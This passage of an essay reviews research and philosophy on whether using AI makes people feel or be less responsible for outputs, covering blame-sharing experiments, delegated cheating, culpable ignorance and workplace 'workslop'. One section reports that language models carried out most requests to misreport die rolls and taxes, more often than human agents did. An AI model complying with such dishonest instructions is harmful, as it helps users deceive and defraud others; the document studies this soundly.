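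If people felt less responsible simply because the work felt less like theirs, one would expect them to take less blame as well as less credit. Respondents instead seem to have followed something like a rule that whoever hands in the work answers for its mistakes. Their answers also fit the image of a good colleague, who is modest about successes and owns up to failures, and a survey can't show whether they behaved that way at the time. It's also unclear whether 55% is high, since nearly half didn't say they took personal responsibility and nobody asked the same people about group work they had done without AI.

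### Sharing blame with an AI or a colleague

Four experiments seem to contradict the idea that AI makes people feel less responsible. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine a bank employee who assesses loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague. The employee was the participant in some versions and someone else in others. Participants were then told that the team had made a mistake, such as setting borrowing limits according to clients' backgrounds, but not which of the two was at fault.

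Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the employee and the teammate, where 100 put all of it on the employee. The table gives the average share they assigned to the employee.

| Study and mistake | Who the employee was | AI teammate | Human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (302 people): discriminatory lending | The participant | 47.81 | 40.81 | 7.00 |
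| Study 2 (602 people): falsified financial information | Someone else | 64.59 | 51.42 | 13.17 |
| Study 2: wrong file numbers | Someone else | 64.96 | 53.83 | 11.13 |
| Study 3 (296 people): loans too large to repay | The participant | 58.85 | 48.49 | 10.36 |
| Study 4 (601 people): discriminatory lending | The participant | 55.64 | 45.30 | 10.34 |
| Study 4: discriminatory lending | Someone else | 64.10 | 55.08 | 9.02 |

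In every comparison, the employee got a larger share when the teammate was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues give the largest difference as 14.17 points in their summary table but 13.17 in their text. The smaller figure is almost certainly right, because the overall difference they report for that study, 12.15, is the average of 13.17 and 11.13.

The researchers did not preregister the studies, so readers can't check whether they chose their analyses before seeing the data. The difference is still unlikely to be due to chance, since it appeared in four separate samples and was highly significant in three, but it is less clear what the answers mean.

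A slider that divides responsibility between two parties measures each party's share, not how much responsibility anyone feels. Someone who feels hardly any responsibility would still move the slider towards herself if she thought it made no sense to blame software, while someone who feels very guilty would leave it in the middle if she thought her colleague should feel just as guilty. The slider can therefore show that people assign a smaller share of the responsibility to an AI teammate than to a colleague, but not whether they feel more responsible themselves.

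Even the shares don't always show people taking the blame. In the first study, participants with an AI teammate gave themselves 48% of the responsibility on average. Their answers had a standard deviation of 33, compared with 24 for participants with a human teammate. Answers spread evenly across the slider would have had a standard deviation of about 29, so many of the participants with an AI teammate must have put the slider near one end or the other, taking most of the responsibility or very little. The average doesn't show this disagreement, and a moral buffer could be quite strong in some of these people and absent in the rest.

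The participants also hadn't done anything themselves; they read about a mistake by an imaginary team, learned that an audit blamed the team, and decided what they would say about it. Nyilasy and colleagues find it remarkable that people accepted responsibility without any reason to think they were at fault. But accepting blame for an imaginary error does people no harm and makes them look good. In the first study, participants who presented themselves more favourably did not detectably take more responsibility, which counts somewhat against this explanation. That result doesn't show how they would react to a real audit.

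Study 2 also gives an example of partial mediation. Nyilasy and colleagues suspected that people blame an AI less because they think it has less autonomy, or freedom to decide for itself. Pairing the employee with an AI raised the employee's rated autonomy, relative to the teammate's, by 17.62 points. Each of those points was associated with about 0.30 points of responsibility. The indirect effect through autonomy was 5.33 points (95% interval 3.06 to 7.88) of the total effect of 12.15, leaving 6.82 points that autonomy did not account for.

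The doubts about Rose and colleagues' mediation also apply to this result, and the doubt about causal direction is especially strong because participants divided the responsibility before they rated autonomy. Having just put most of the responsibility on the employee, they may have inferred that the employee had made the decisions. Responsibility would then have affected the ratings of autonomy, instead of the other way round.

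In a cleaner comparison, Study 4 had some participants judge themselves and others judge an employee called Jo. Those who judged themselves were more lenient, by 8.5 points when the teammate was an AI and by 9.8 points when it was a colleague. If AI gave people a special excuse for their own mistakes, the gap should have been larger with the AI, but it was about the same. However, Nyilasy and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Dong and Bocian, which reports that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's.

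### Less than alone, more than with a colleague

Rose and colleagues compared people who used AI with people who worked by hand, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. Both results can be true of the same person. In an invented example, a writer rates her responsibility at 9 out of 10 for a text she wrote alone, 7 for one she wrote with AI and 5 for one she wrote with a colleague. Using AI then lowers her felt responsibility by two points compared with writing alone and raises it by two points compared with writing with a colleague.

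The AI system's effect on the analyst's sense of responsibility therefore depends on who used to write the briefings. If she wrote them herself, she probably feels less responsible now. If she gave them to a junior colleague, she may well feel more responsible, because she can no longer tell herself that a competent adult looked after the references. The cases that worry Cummings, in weapons and hospitals, usually involve software taking over a judgment that one person would otherwise have made alone. But hospital teams and ships' crews also share decisions, and for them the comparison with a colleague may be more relevant.

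The results with colleagues are also consistent with the premise that felt responsibility rises and falls with ownership. Draxler and colleagues' participants felt slightly more ownership with an AI ghostwriter than with a human one. If people also take more of the responsibility with an AI, ownership and responsibility are moving together, as the premise predicts. These findings come from different people doing different tasks, so the match is only suggestive. Still, they fit the premise better than they fit the simpler idea that AI always reduces responsibility.

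The stakes might explain the remaining differences, since a developer may take a production system more seriously than an experimental writing task. However, Nyilasy and colleagues' participants assigned about the same responsibility to an employee whether the team had falsified clients' finances or mixed up file numbers (p = .359). Both mistakes were imaginary, though, and real consequences might affect judgments of responsibility more than a more serious story does.

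The timing of the question may matter more. Faas and colleagues asked people about their responsibility after a crash, and Nyilasy and colleagues asked after an audit had found a mistake. The analyst is deciding at nearly six o'clock whether to look up a fourth reference, and as far as she knows, nothing is wrong with the briefing. She needs something close to what the philosopher Hans Jonas called a sense of responsibility. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes this as thinking critically and in advance about what one's actions might do to oneself and others, as distinct from being liable for damage or punishment afterwards.

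People can accept responsibility in general and still not think ahead in this way. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which respondents said they accepted responsibility when operating one. Yet their sense of agency, the feeling of being in control, had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back the wheel if something went wrong. The more they trusted the car, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the road to take over. Agency isn't the same as felt responsibility, so the study doesn't show that feeling responsible makes no difference. But it suggests that asking a person whether she accepts responsibility is a poor substitute for asking her, while she can still check the output, how much she thinks depends on her checking it.

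## Whether distance changes how people behave

The third premise of the extended argument is that people who feel less answerable for an output behave worse with it. The analyst might use the AI system to do something she knows is wrong, such as asking for a briefing that hides how much flood insurance costs. Or she might want an accurate briefing but do too little to make sure she gets one, which is closer to what happened. Most of the relevant experiments concern the first kind of conduct, and they build on older research into people who act through other people.

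### Acting through other people

In a dictator game, one person divides some money and another has to accept the division. Economists have run versions in which the first person can leave the decision to an agent. *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Hüholt, 2026), a dissertation from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, summarises this research. Delegation leads to more selfish decisions, and other people punish delegators less for selfish decisions and reward them less for generous ones.

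The lighter punishment makes the selfishness harder to interpret. Someone may keep more money because the agent's involvement eases her conscience, which would be a moral buffer, or just because she expects less punishment.

People can also protect their conscience by not finding out whether their choices hurt someone. In a 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, participants could learn at no cost whether the option that paid them more would hurt another player. Many took the higher payment without checking. Researchers call this room for excuses *moral wiggle room* because it lets people behave selfishly without admitting it to themselves.

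The analyst's decision not to check nine references is a little like this, since she can't feel bad about an error she hasn't found. But Dana's participants could look without giving anything up, so those who didn't plausibly preferred not to know. Looking up nine articles takes time, and the analyst may have skipped it only because she wanted to go home.

### Rolling dice through a machine

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied whether people cheat more when software acts for them. They ran 13 experiments and registered those with human participants in advance. In the first two main studies, participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each one, earning from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, the average for ten rolls of a fair die.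 Honest reports paid 35 cents and ten sixes paid 60, so lying could earn at most 25 cents extra.

In the first study, with 597 people, one group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups instructed a simple program to report them. One group wrote a rule for each number, another chose one of three datasets to train the program on, and the third set a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The second study, with 801 people, let people in these three groups choose whether to use the program. The table covers only those who used it and the group that had no program.

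| How participants reported | Honest in study 1 (95% interval) | Honest in study 2 (95% interval) | What counted as honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% (90–98) | 95% (93–99) | Every report matched the roll |
| By writing rules | about 75% (67–81) | about 75% (67–84) | Every rule matched the roll |
| By choosing training data | about 50% (43–60) | about 50% (37–58) | The honest dataset out of three |
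| By setting a goal | about 15% (8–19) | about 15% (10–25) | The "maximize accuracy" end of the dial |

Köbis and colleagues explain this pattern by arguing that people find it easier to cheat and still think of themselves as honest when they don't have to state the lie. A person who writes a rule that turns every 1 into a 6 has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can bring about the same lie without stating it. *Tempted to cheat?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview with two of the researchers, compares this to asking someone to "minimize my tax burden" and deliberately ignoring how they do it.

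The fall to 15% partly reflects how the researchers counted honesty. Only one of the seven dial positions was honest, so people who turned the dial at random would have been honest 14% of the time. But people weren't choosing at random. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of the dishonest participants cheated as much as they could, which is at least 28% of everyone who used the dial and twice what chance would produce. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of these categories.

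A harder problem is that the dial may have made cheating seem permitted. Someone who sees a "maximize profit" setting on the researchers' own screen could reasonably conclude that the researchers don't mind if she uses it. She would then have no guilt to avoid. People may also treat the options a company offers in ordinary software as a guide to what is acceptable, but that is different from hiding the wrong from themselves.

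The rules don't fit the explanation well either. Participants who wrote rules had to state every lie, yet the share who were honest was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reported for themselves. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this. Perhaps a program makes even an explicit lie feel more remote, or people find it easier to fill in a false rule than to look at a 1 and report a 6.

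Köbis and colleagues also predicted that more people would delegate when they could give vaguer instructions, but about half delegated whichever kind they could give. People took advantage of the vagueness when they had it, but they did not seem to seek it out.

These two studies also can't separate the effect of using a machine from the effect of giving a vague instruction, because no participants set a dial for a human agent. An employee whose manager tells him to maximise profit might cheat as well, and his manager might feel just as honest.

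### Instructions in plain language

The third main study is closer to the analyst's situation, because she writes to the AI system much as she would to a colleague rather than setting a dial. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-roll task, once for a person and once for a chatbot. Participants said they had intended about 25% of the instructions to ask for cheating. They did not ask the chatbot for significantly more cheating than the person (p = .12). Independent raters who read the instructions without knowing who they were for saw no difference either.

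This result raises another doubt about the proposed mechanism. Köbis and colleagues list plain language alongside training data and goal-setting because it lets people be vague. Participants could have written something like "do whatever seems best for me". Yet they cheated about as often as with explicit rules, and far less often than with the dial. So the chance to be vague doesn't seem to be enough to increase cheating, and the options on the screen may matter a good deal.

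The fourth main study replaced the dice with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their income, and 35% of what they reported went to the Red Cross as tax. Among the 695 people in the analysis, those instructing a chatbot intended it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for those instructing a human agent. The difference is statistically significant (p = .001) but small. Köbis and colleagues point out that it could still add up to a lot of money across a whole country's taxes.

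In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent instead of instructing one. They saw how several agents had reported past rolls, and they preferred dishonest ones. They were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine than if it was a person.

Delegating to a machine instead of a person may also increase cheating, even if users feel just as responsible, because the machine is less likely to refuse. Köbis and colleagues recruited people to act as agents and paid them for carrying out their instructions as intended. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that these people carried out 42% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, while the language model GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%. Three other models also complied in most cases. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting,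 added to the end of the user's instructions. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Delegating to software doesn't always make people behave worse. Köbis and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Fernández Domingos and others in which delegation to artificial agents encouraged cooperation in a game about a shared risk. People who have to give instructions in advance may think more about fairness than people who react in the moment.

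### Whether participants felt less responsible

Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, says that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". This is close to Cummings's idea, but the experiments provide little evidence about the feeling of distance. At the end of each study, Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt for their choices, but they report that the answers had no "clear interpretation". They therefore infer the moral cost in their account from how people behaved.

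The unclear answers don't refute the account, because the groups differed in how much wrong they had done. In an invented example, honest people rate their guilt at 1 out of 7, people who lie directly at 6, and people who cheat with a dial at 3. If 5% of the people who report for themselves cheat, that group's average is 1.25, and if 85% of the people who use the dial cheat, their average is 2.7. The dial group feels guiltier on average even though each of its cheaters feels half as guilty as someone who lies directly. Comparing only the cheaters would not solve this, since those in the dial group include many people who would otherwise have been honest and may feel guilty more easily.

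The experiments show fairly convincingly that the way people give instructions can change how much they cheat. But the premise is that people feel less responsible and behave worse as a result, and here only the change in behavior was clear. The participants also had nothing like the analyst's briefing, so any distance they felt was from an act, not from a product they hadn't written.

### Choosing to involve ChatGPT

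In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025), participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. They could choose to have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the recipient a payment code, although this made the experiment much longer. About 35% used ChatGPT, and they gave the recipient significantly less money. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program did the same job. Participants had less reason to see this program as an agent that could share responsibility.

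People chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and those who did may have meant to keep more money from the start. Yet people with a prosocial disposition were more likely to involve it than self-interested people. Tontrup and Sprigman suggest that prosocial people feel worse about behaving selfishly and so gain more from shifting the moral burden to the AI. That is plausible, but a normally generous person who wanted the money that day might both keep more of it and turn to ChatGPT to share the blame. ChatGPT would then have made her feel better without changing how much she gave.

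To avoid this problem, researchers could compare everyone who could involve ChatGPT with everyone who could involve only the ordinary program, whether or not they did. Any effect would look much smaller, because the averages would include people who involved neither. If ChatGPT led 35% of people to give a dollar less each, average giving in the whole group would fall by only 35 cents.

Tontrup and Sprigman did measure responsibility, and found that participants who attributed more of it to the AI were more likely to involve the AI, as one would expect if they were looking for a moral buffer. But this finding only links responsibility to the decision to involve the AI, while the premise requires a link to how people then behaved.

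### Handing over a donation decision

Hüholt studied a decision in which people had no money to gain. Participants chose between donations to two effective charities, either $5 for a mosquito net that would protect one child or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. They could also delegate the choice, in which case they would never learn the outcome. Some could delegate to another participant, and the rest to an AI.

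In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated when they could delegate to an AI and 6.75% when they could delegate to a person. The second experiment drew on broader samples in Germany and the United States, 4,843 people in all. It also asked them about responsibility on a five-point scale:

| Who could take over the decision | Share who delegated | Responsibility among those who delegated | Responsibility among those who didn't | Average for everyone |
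|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 18.3% | 3.21 | 3.97 | 3.83 |
| An AI | 27.8% | 3.13 | 4.13 | 3.85 |

People who delegated felt less responsible than people who decided for themselves, and the gap was larger when they delegated to an AI (1.00 point) than to a person (0.76). Hüholt takes this as a sign that AI is especially good at relieving people of responsibility, but she acknowledges that people who already felt less responsible may have been more inclined to delegate.

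The last column, derived from the others, gives a reason to doubt that AI offers extra relief. Hüholt assigned people to the two conditions at random, so the fairest comparison is between the averages for everyone, which are practically equal. Two-thirds of the larger gap comes from people who *didn't* delegate, because they felt more responsible when the alternative was an AI. Perhaps people who would otherwise have decided reluctantly delegated to the AI, and the remaining people cared more. Having an AI available seems to have changed who delegated without lowering how responsible people felt overall. The scores also combine how responsible people felt with how responsible they wanted to be and how much moral obligation they felt, so they measure felt responsibility only roughly.

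Hüholt's results on beliefs are more persuasive. For some participants, the donation was real in one case out of ten, while for others the decision was hypothetical. When an AI was available, people rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 for real decisions and 2.63 for hypothetical ones. When the alternative was a person, the rating was 2.47 either way. Hüholt concludes that people talk themselves into trusting the AI when they want to be rid of a real decision. The shift is small, and the average stayed below the middle of the scale. But nothing about AI had changed between the conditions, so what people knew can't easily explain the shift.

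When participants in the first experiment explained why they delegated, 44% of those who chose the AI said it would make a better decision, compared with 4% of those who chose a person. Participants had no information about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained to imitate other participants' choices.

If the analyst trusts the AI system's references partly because she would like to stop checking them, her desire for relief is producing something like automation bias. She might check less while still feeling fully responsible, because she sincerely believes the references are sound, so a questionnaire about felt responsibility would not detect this bias.

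The experiments suggest that some people want to avoid moral decisions and that an AI makes avoiding them more attractive, which supports part of Cummings's account. They do not show that anyone behaved worse, since leaving a choice between two good charities to an AI harms nobody.

### Guilt about personal messages

A moral buffer doesn't seem to always make people more comfortable. PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous*, an article by the researchers, describes five experiments in which hundreds of participants imagined using generative AI to write appreciation emails, birthday cards and love letters. In every scenario, people felt guiltier than when they imagined writing the message themselves.

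This guilt seems to concern the false claim of authorship more than the content, which may be kind and true. The researchers attribute it to a "source-credit discrepancy", in which the sender takes credit for words that came from somewhere else. Danielle Hass, one of the researchers, told TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living* that "it's not just using AI that creates discomfort". Signing a shop-bought card involves no such discrepancy, because nobody thinks the signer wrote the verse.

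One could test this by varying whether the sender tells the recipient about the AI. If her guilt is about a false claim of authorship, telling the recipient should remove most of it. If some guilt remains, she may feel that the recipient deserved the effort of a handwritten letter, and admitting that she made no effort would hardly help.

When a text feels less like her own, a person may therefore feel less answerable for its mistakes but more uneasy about signing it. The analyst could relieve that unease by adding "drafted with AI" to the briefing. Her director would then know how she had made it, which is useful, but the false reference would still be there. People can relieve guilt about authorship without checking anything, so it is a poor substitute for concern about accuracy.

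The experiments also don't show how people behave when they feel this guilt. Participants only imagined the messages, and imagined guilt may be stronger than the guilt people feel when they are busy and the card is due. Real use may also change this guilt. Dodson and Henniger (2026), in *Guilt In the Use of Generative AI By University Students*, found that students who used generative AI more for schoolwork felt less guilty about it. They may have got used to using it, or the students who felt guilty may have avoided it.

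### Moral relativism

Zhao, He and Guan (2026), in *The ethical costs of artificial intelligence*, suggest that using AI at work makes people more morally relativist, meaning more inclined to think that right and wrong depend on the person or the culture. They argue that this shift leads people to break workplace norms more often and to judge other people's misconduct more leniently. They found support for this account in two experiments and a three-wave survey of Chinese and American employees. The effects were stronger among employees who saw being moral as less central to who they are.

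Even if Zhao and colleagues are right, a change in a person's general view of morality would not be a moral buffer in Cummings's sense. It should also affect what she does without the tool, such as claiming expenses or reviewing a report she wrote by hand, and it wouldn't depend on whether a particular text felt like hers.

Moral relativism also does not obviously lead to bad behavior, since someone can believe that moral standards vary between cultures and still hold herself strictly to her own. The claim that relativism leads to misconduct needs its own evidence, and a survey can provide only part of it. Surveying people in three waves helps establish which change came first, but a stressful job could produce the same sequence by pushing employees to use more AI, grow cynical about rules and then break them.

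The leniency towards others may matter more for generated text. If colleagues who use AI judge one another's mistakes more gently, the analyst may expect a mild reaction when a reference turns out to be false. She would then have less reason to check, even if she felt as responsible as ever.

### Careless approval

Almost none of this evidence concerns people who read a generated output, could check it, and pass it on too soon. Köbis and colleagues' participants gave instructions and had no output to review. Hüholt's participants knew they would never see the decision they had delegated.

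The motives also differ. A participant who reports ten sixes through a program earns up to 25 cents from the lie. The analyst gains only the time she saved by not looking up a false reference, and the reference may damage her reputation. A buffer could still make her less careful, but only if skipping a check would otherwise make her uncomfortable, which it won't if she thinks checking three of the twelve references is adequate.

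Hüholt cites a 2023 study by Krügel and others that comes closer to the analyst's situation, because its participants could have corrected a machine's decision. They left it uncorrected when it benefited them, so they had a selfish reason to approve it. The analyst would have a similar reason if a false reference happened to support the recommendation she wanted to make.

Hüholt's dissertation also describes two experiments, with 393 and 492 participants, on whether people want an explanation of an AI's decision when declining it saves no time. The AI decided a dilemma about either human lives or damage to property. Most participants wanted the explanation, about equally often in both kinds of dilemma. Participants were less interested when the AI had decided as they would have.

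The high interest suggests that people don't generally avoid examining what a machine has done, at least when they have time. Many skipped checks are therefore more likely due to a lack of time than to a wish to stay ignorant. However, participants only observed the AI's decision and didn't have to approve it or answer for it. An explanation of a life-and-death choice is also presumably more interesting than a list of references.

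The evidence from programming also only weakly supports the premise. Oertel and colleagues' participants tested generated code about as often as their own. Pinto and colleagues' students left most of their agents' code unread, but they had far too much of it to read. Rose and colleagues' finding is about how responsible people felt, not how carefully they checked.

Researchers could study careless approval with the analyst's own task. Everyone would get the same generated briefing with twelve references, one of them false, and the same amount of time. For a random half, the software would also choose the topic and the layout, which should make them feel less responsible without making the references harder to check. Before the check, the researchers would measure how responsible each person felt, and then they would count how many references each person looked up.

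Even a modest difference in how many references people check could matter. Someone who looks up five of the twelve at random has a 42% chance of finding the false one, compared with 25% for someone who looks up three. With about 125 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size in the share of people who find it.

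## Whether the user is in fact less responsible

People who use AI may feel less responsible for its output because they are less responsible. If so, the feeling is accurate and there is little wrong with it. Experiments on how people feel and behave can't settle whether users are less responsible, because that is a question about what people deserve.

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for what she did if and only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains. Matthias relied on the same two conditions. On one standard view, found in the encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility*, she had control if she could have acted otherwise.

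Neither condition requires a person to have made a thing or to feel that it is her own. Using AI therefore makes the analyst less responsible for her briefing only if it gave her less control over what she sent or left her ignorant in a way that excuses her.

### "I did not write it"

The analyst might say that she is less responsible for the false reference because she didn't write it. She would be assuming that people are responsible for a text only to the extent that they produced it, and that the AI system produced this one.

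The second premise is mostly true. Camargo argues that a developer who reviews generated code doesn't thereby become its producer, and the same seems true of an analyst who reviews a generated briefing. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) instead treats an author as someone who can defend a work, respond to challenges, and revise or retract it. The analyst could do most of that, so she might count as the author of a text she didn't write. But this is largely a disagreement about the word "author", and the argument fails anyway because its first premise is false.

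Suppose a junior doctor writes a prescription for ten times the right dose and a consultant signs it without looking. The patient's family could fairly blame the consultant, and also a hospital pharmacist who approved it without checking. A politician answers for a false statistic in her speech even if her speechwriter put it there. These people are responsible for their own acts of signing, approving or speaking. The analyst is likewise responsible for sending the briefing, even if an AI wrote it.

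Camargo's account helps explain why it matters so little who wrote the text. He says that assigning responsibility for a failure requires a relevant contribution, a duty that applied, and evidence connecting the two. Approving a text counts as a contribution, just as writing it does. The analyst contributed by sending the briefing, and her job gave her a duty to inform the director accurately. Evidence is needed to prove that someone is responsible, but destroying it doesn't make her any less responsible.

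The analyst should compare herself with someone who garbled a reference from memory and didn't look it up, and the two seem about equally careless. A defender of the premise could reply that people who write falsehoods usually seem worse than people who let them through. For example, a reporter who invents a quotation deserves more blame than the editor who doesn't notice. But the reporter lied and the editor was only careless, so they differ in more than who wrote the words. If the reporter had misheard the quotation and not bothered to confirm it, the difference in blame would be much smaller.

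De Fine Licht (2026) makes a more cautious version of the argument in *AI Workslop*. Someone who asks an AI system to "draft the report" gets a lot of content that she never chose and may never inspect. De Fine Licht thinks this distance does not remove her responsibility but may reduce her blame, because she endorsed the result less explicitly and consciously. He draws on the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, but notes that they concern deliberate cheating.

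This comes close to treating the moral buffer itself as an excuse, and the experiments are an awkward basis for it. Participants who turned the dial towards profit presumably had a fair idea of what the program would do. If vague instructions reduced their blame, anyone could become less blameworthy by deliberately not saying what she wanted. The excuse is more plausible for someone who didn't mean to be vague and honestly failed to notice what she was passing on. But then her excuse is her ignorance, which doesn't always reduce blame.

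### "I could not have known"

The analyst believed all twelve references were real. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle is not to blame, and the analyst may think her ignorance excuses her in the same way.

The difference is that she could have found out. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy states the usual rule that ignorance excuses a person unless they are culpable for the ignorance itself. Philosophers disagree about when people are culpable for their ignorance.

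*Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes volitionism, the view that people are culpable for their ignorance only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better. On this view, the analyst is culpable if she thought "I should check the other nine" and went home anyway. She isn't culpable if she sincerely thought checking three was enough, unless her mistake resulted from an earlier choice she knew was wrong, such as skipping a training course. Volitionism therefore excuses many people, and it has the odd result that a user who has never wondered whether AI systems invent references has a better excuse than one who worries about it and checks too few.

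Under attributionism, the rival view in Wieland's account, people are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. The analyst's three checks show some concern. But if she would have looked up all twelve references for a briefing about her own house, she may have cared too little about the director's decision and the households it affects, although most people do take more trouble over their own affairs.

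Rudy rejects volitionism because he thinks it relies on too narrow an idea of control. On his "capacitarian" alternative, roughly, a person has control over whether she knows something if she has the ability and a fair opportunity to find out, even if it doesn't occur to her to try. The analyst clearly had the ability, since she had just used it three times. Whether she had a fair opportunity depends on her deadline.

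She needed to foresee only that one of the nine articles might be missing, not that this particular one was. If, for illustration, the AI system invents one reference in twenty, independently each time, nine unchecked references have a 37% chance of including at least one false one. If it invents one in a hundred, the chance is about 9%. Nine quick searches seem worth doing to remove either risk from a document that someone will use to make a decision.

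The law of negligence also depends on what people can foresee. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that this makes negligence hard to apply to users of AI agents, which may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction, but expects it to become more relevant as the risks become better known. The risk of unreliable text is already well known. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) mentions lawyers fined $1,000 to $15,000 for relying on AI-generated advice. A professional who generates a briefing in 2026 would struggle to claim she had no reason to be suspicious.

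According to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI system's text may misrepresent even the documents it has retrieved, so in practice users must either verify every citation or accept responsibility for errors. Accepting responsibility is fair only if the errors harm no one but the user. The analyst can accept the risk of looking foolish, but she can't accept on behalf of the director and the households the risk of a bad decision about flood insurance, at least not without telling anyone.

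Ignorance would excuse her in other cases. If the article had existed and supported her text, but its author had faked the data, no reasonable check would have revealed this. She would also have an excuse if her employer had told her that another team verified every reference. De Fine Licht adds that managers sometimes give people tasks outside their expertise, which can leave them unable to tell adequate output from output that only looks adequate. That might excuse a subtle mistake about insurance, but not the missing article, because checking whether an article exists takes no knowledge of insurance.

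Even if the analyst is to blame for her ignorance, it isn't obvious how much of what follows is her fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a debate about whether people are responsible only for consequences that they foresaw. The analyst could easily have foreseen that the director might rely on a false claim, but she could hardly have foreseen that a particular town would lose its subsidy. Luck also affects who gets blamed. A colleague who checks only three of his twelve references is just as careless, but nobody will blame him if none of them happen to be false.

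### "It is only a tool"

One could argue that an AI system is only a tool, so its user is responsible for everything it produces. Johanna Larsson's joke about blaming the toaster suggests this view. It assumes that a tool can't be responsible for anything, and that the user must therefore be responsible for all of its output.

Some philosophers dispute the claim that an AI tool can't be responsible for its output. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't follow that the user is responsible, because other people may be. If a roofer falls because a foreman gave him a ladder that was too short and an hour to finish the job, the ladder isn't to blame, but the foreman may be, rather than the roofer.

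De Fine Licht considers these other people in his analysis of "workslop", AI-generated work that looks adequate but lacks the substance the task requires. In a survey he cites of American full-time desk workers, 52.5% admitted passing on AI-generated work they thought was poor, unhelpful or done with little effort. In the previous month, 37.6% had received workslop, and they estimated that they lost about 3.3 hours a month to it.

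He separates whether sending workslop is wrong from whether the sender deserves blame. In his view, sending it is wrong when it imposes substantial burdens on others that the sender could reasonably have prevented and that would not have arisen anyway. The sender's convenience counts for little, so a worker can't justify saving half an hour by pointing out that a colleague lost only an hour. By this standard, the analyst probably did something wrong. The false reference could have misled the director, and she would have caught it with a few searches. A rushed briefing she wrote herself might have been worse in other ways, but she would have been very unlikely to cite an article that doesn't exist.

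People can do wrong and still have a good excuse. Workers usually control how carefully they check an output and whether they tell others how they made it. Managers control workloads, deadlines, training and performance targets, and sometimes require people to use AI. If the analyst's manager demands six briefings a day and measures only speed, she may have no real chance to check more than three references in each. Blaming only her would then make her a moral crumple zone. De Fine Licht thinks managers will often bear more responsibility than workers. Managers can also have excuses, such as small budgets or orders from above, but a claim of ignorance is less plausible when they keep seeing bad work.

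He also excuses workers who can't safely say that a deadline makes proper checking impossible. In the same survey, people who sent more workslop tended to report lower psychological safety, meaning they felt less able to raise problems without being punished. This is only a correlation, and the excuse has limits. The analyst could have taken ten seconds to write "I have checked three of the twelve references" at the top of the briefing. Her excuse is strong if her employer would punish her for that sentence, but weak if she left it out to avoid looking lazy.

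Camargo's example of the student who can't enrol supports a similar conclusion. Who introduced the fault, who should have caught it and who must repair the service are separate questions, and saying "we co-created it" answers none of them. The example is hypothetical, but one case is enough to show that these questions can have different answers. It also suggests that a user may lack authority, since a developer who reads a change carefully can't do much about a fault if nobody has authorised her to stop the release.

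A manager can be responsible without making the analyst any less so. If two flatmates both forget to lock the front door, neither is less careless because the other forgot too. The manager may be to blame for never training anyone to check references, and the analyst for not checking them when she had time.

### Less credit, but no less blame

The analyst would probably deserve less praise if the briefing had been excellent. *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) argues that people can deserve blame for a bad outcome through negligence alone, but deserve credit for a good one only if they contributed some effort, talent or sacrifice. AI reduces the effort and talent needed to produce a good text, but users still have plenty of opportunity to be negligent. They may therefore deserve full blame for a bad output but not full credit for a good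 one.

This suggests that the analyst's weaker feeling of ownership could be correct in one way. She is right if she concludes that she shouldn't accept compliments on the briefing's prose because she didn't write it, and wrong only if she also concludes that she needn't answer for the briefing. The students and professionals in Nderemani's survey, who more often took the blame for AI work than the credit, seem to have judged this roughly correctly.

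*What Makes Creation Human?* describes users in this position as "losing on both sides", because they bear full responsibility but share the credit with the system. However, users also save the work that would have earned them the credit, so those who chose to use the system can't fairly complain about sharing it. The complaint is stronger when people have no choice. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect "achievement gaps", in which people supervise AI systems that produce good work but can't claim the results as their own achievements. If an employer requires this arrangement, workers lose the credit, keep the risk of blame and may not even get the saved time.

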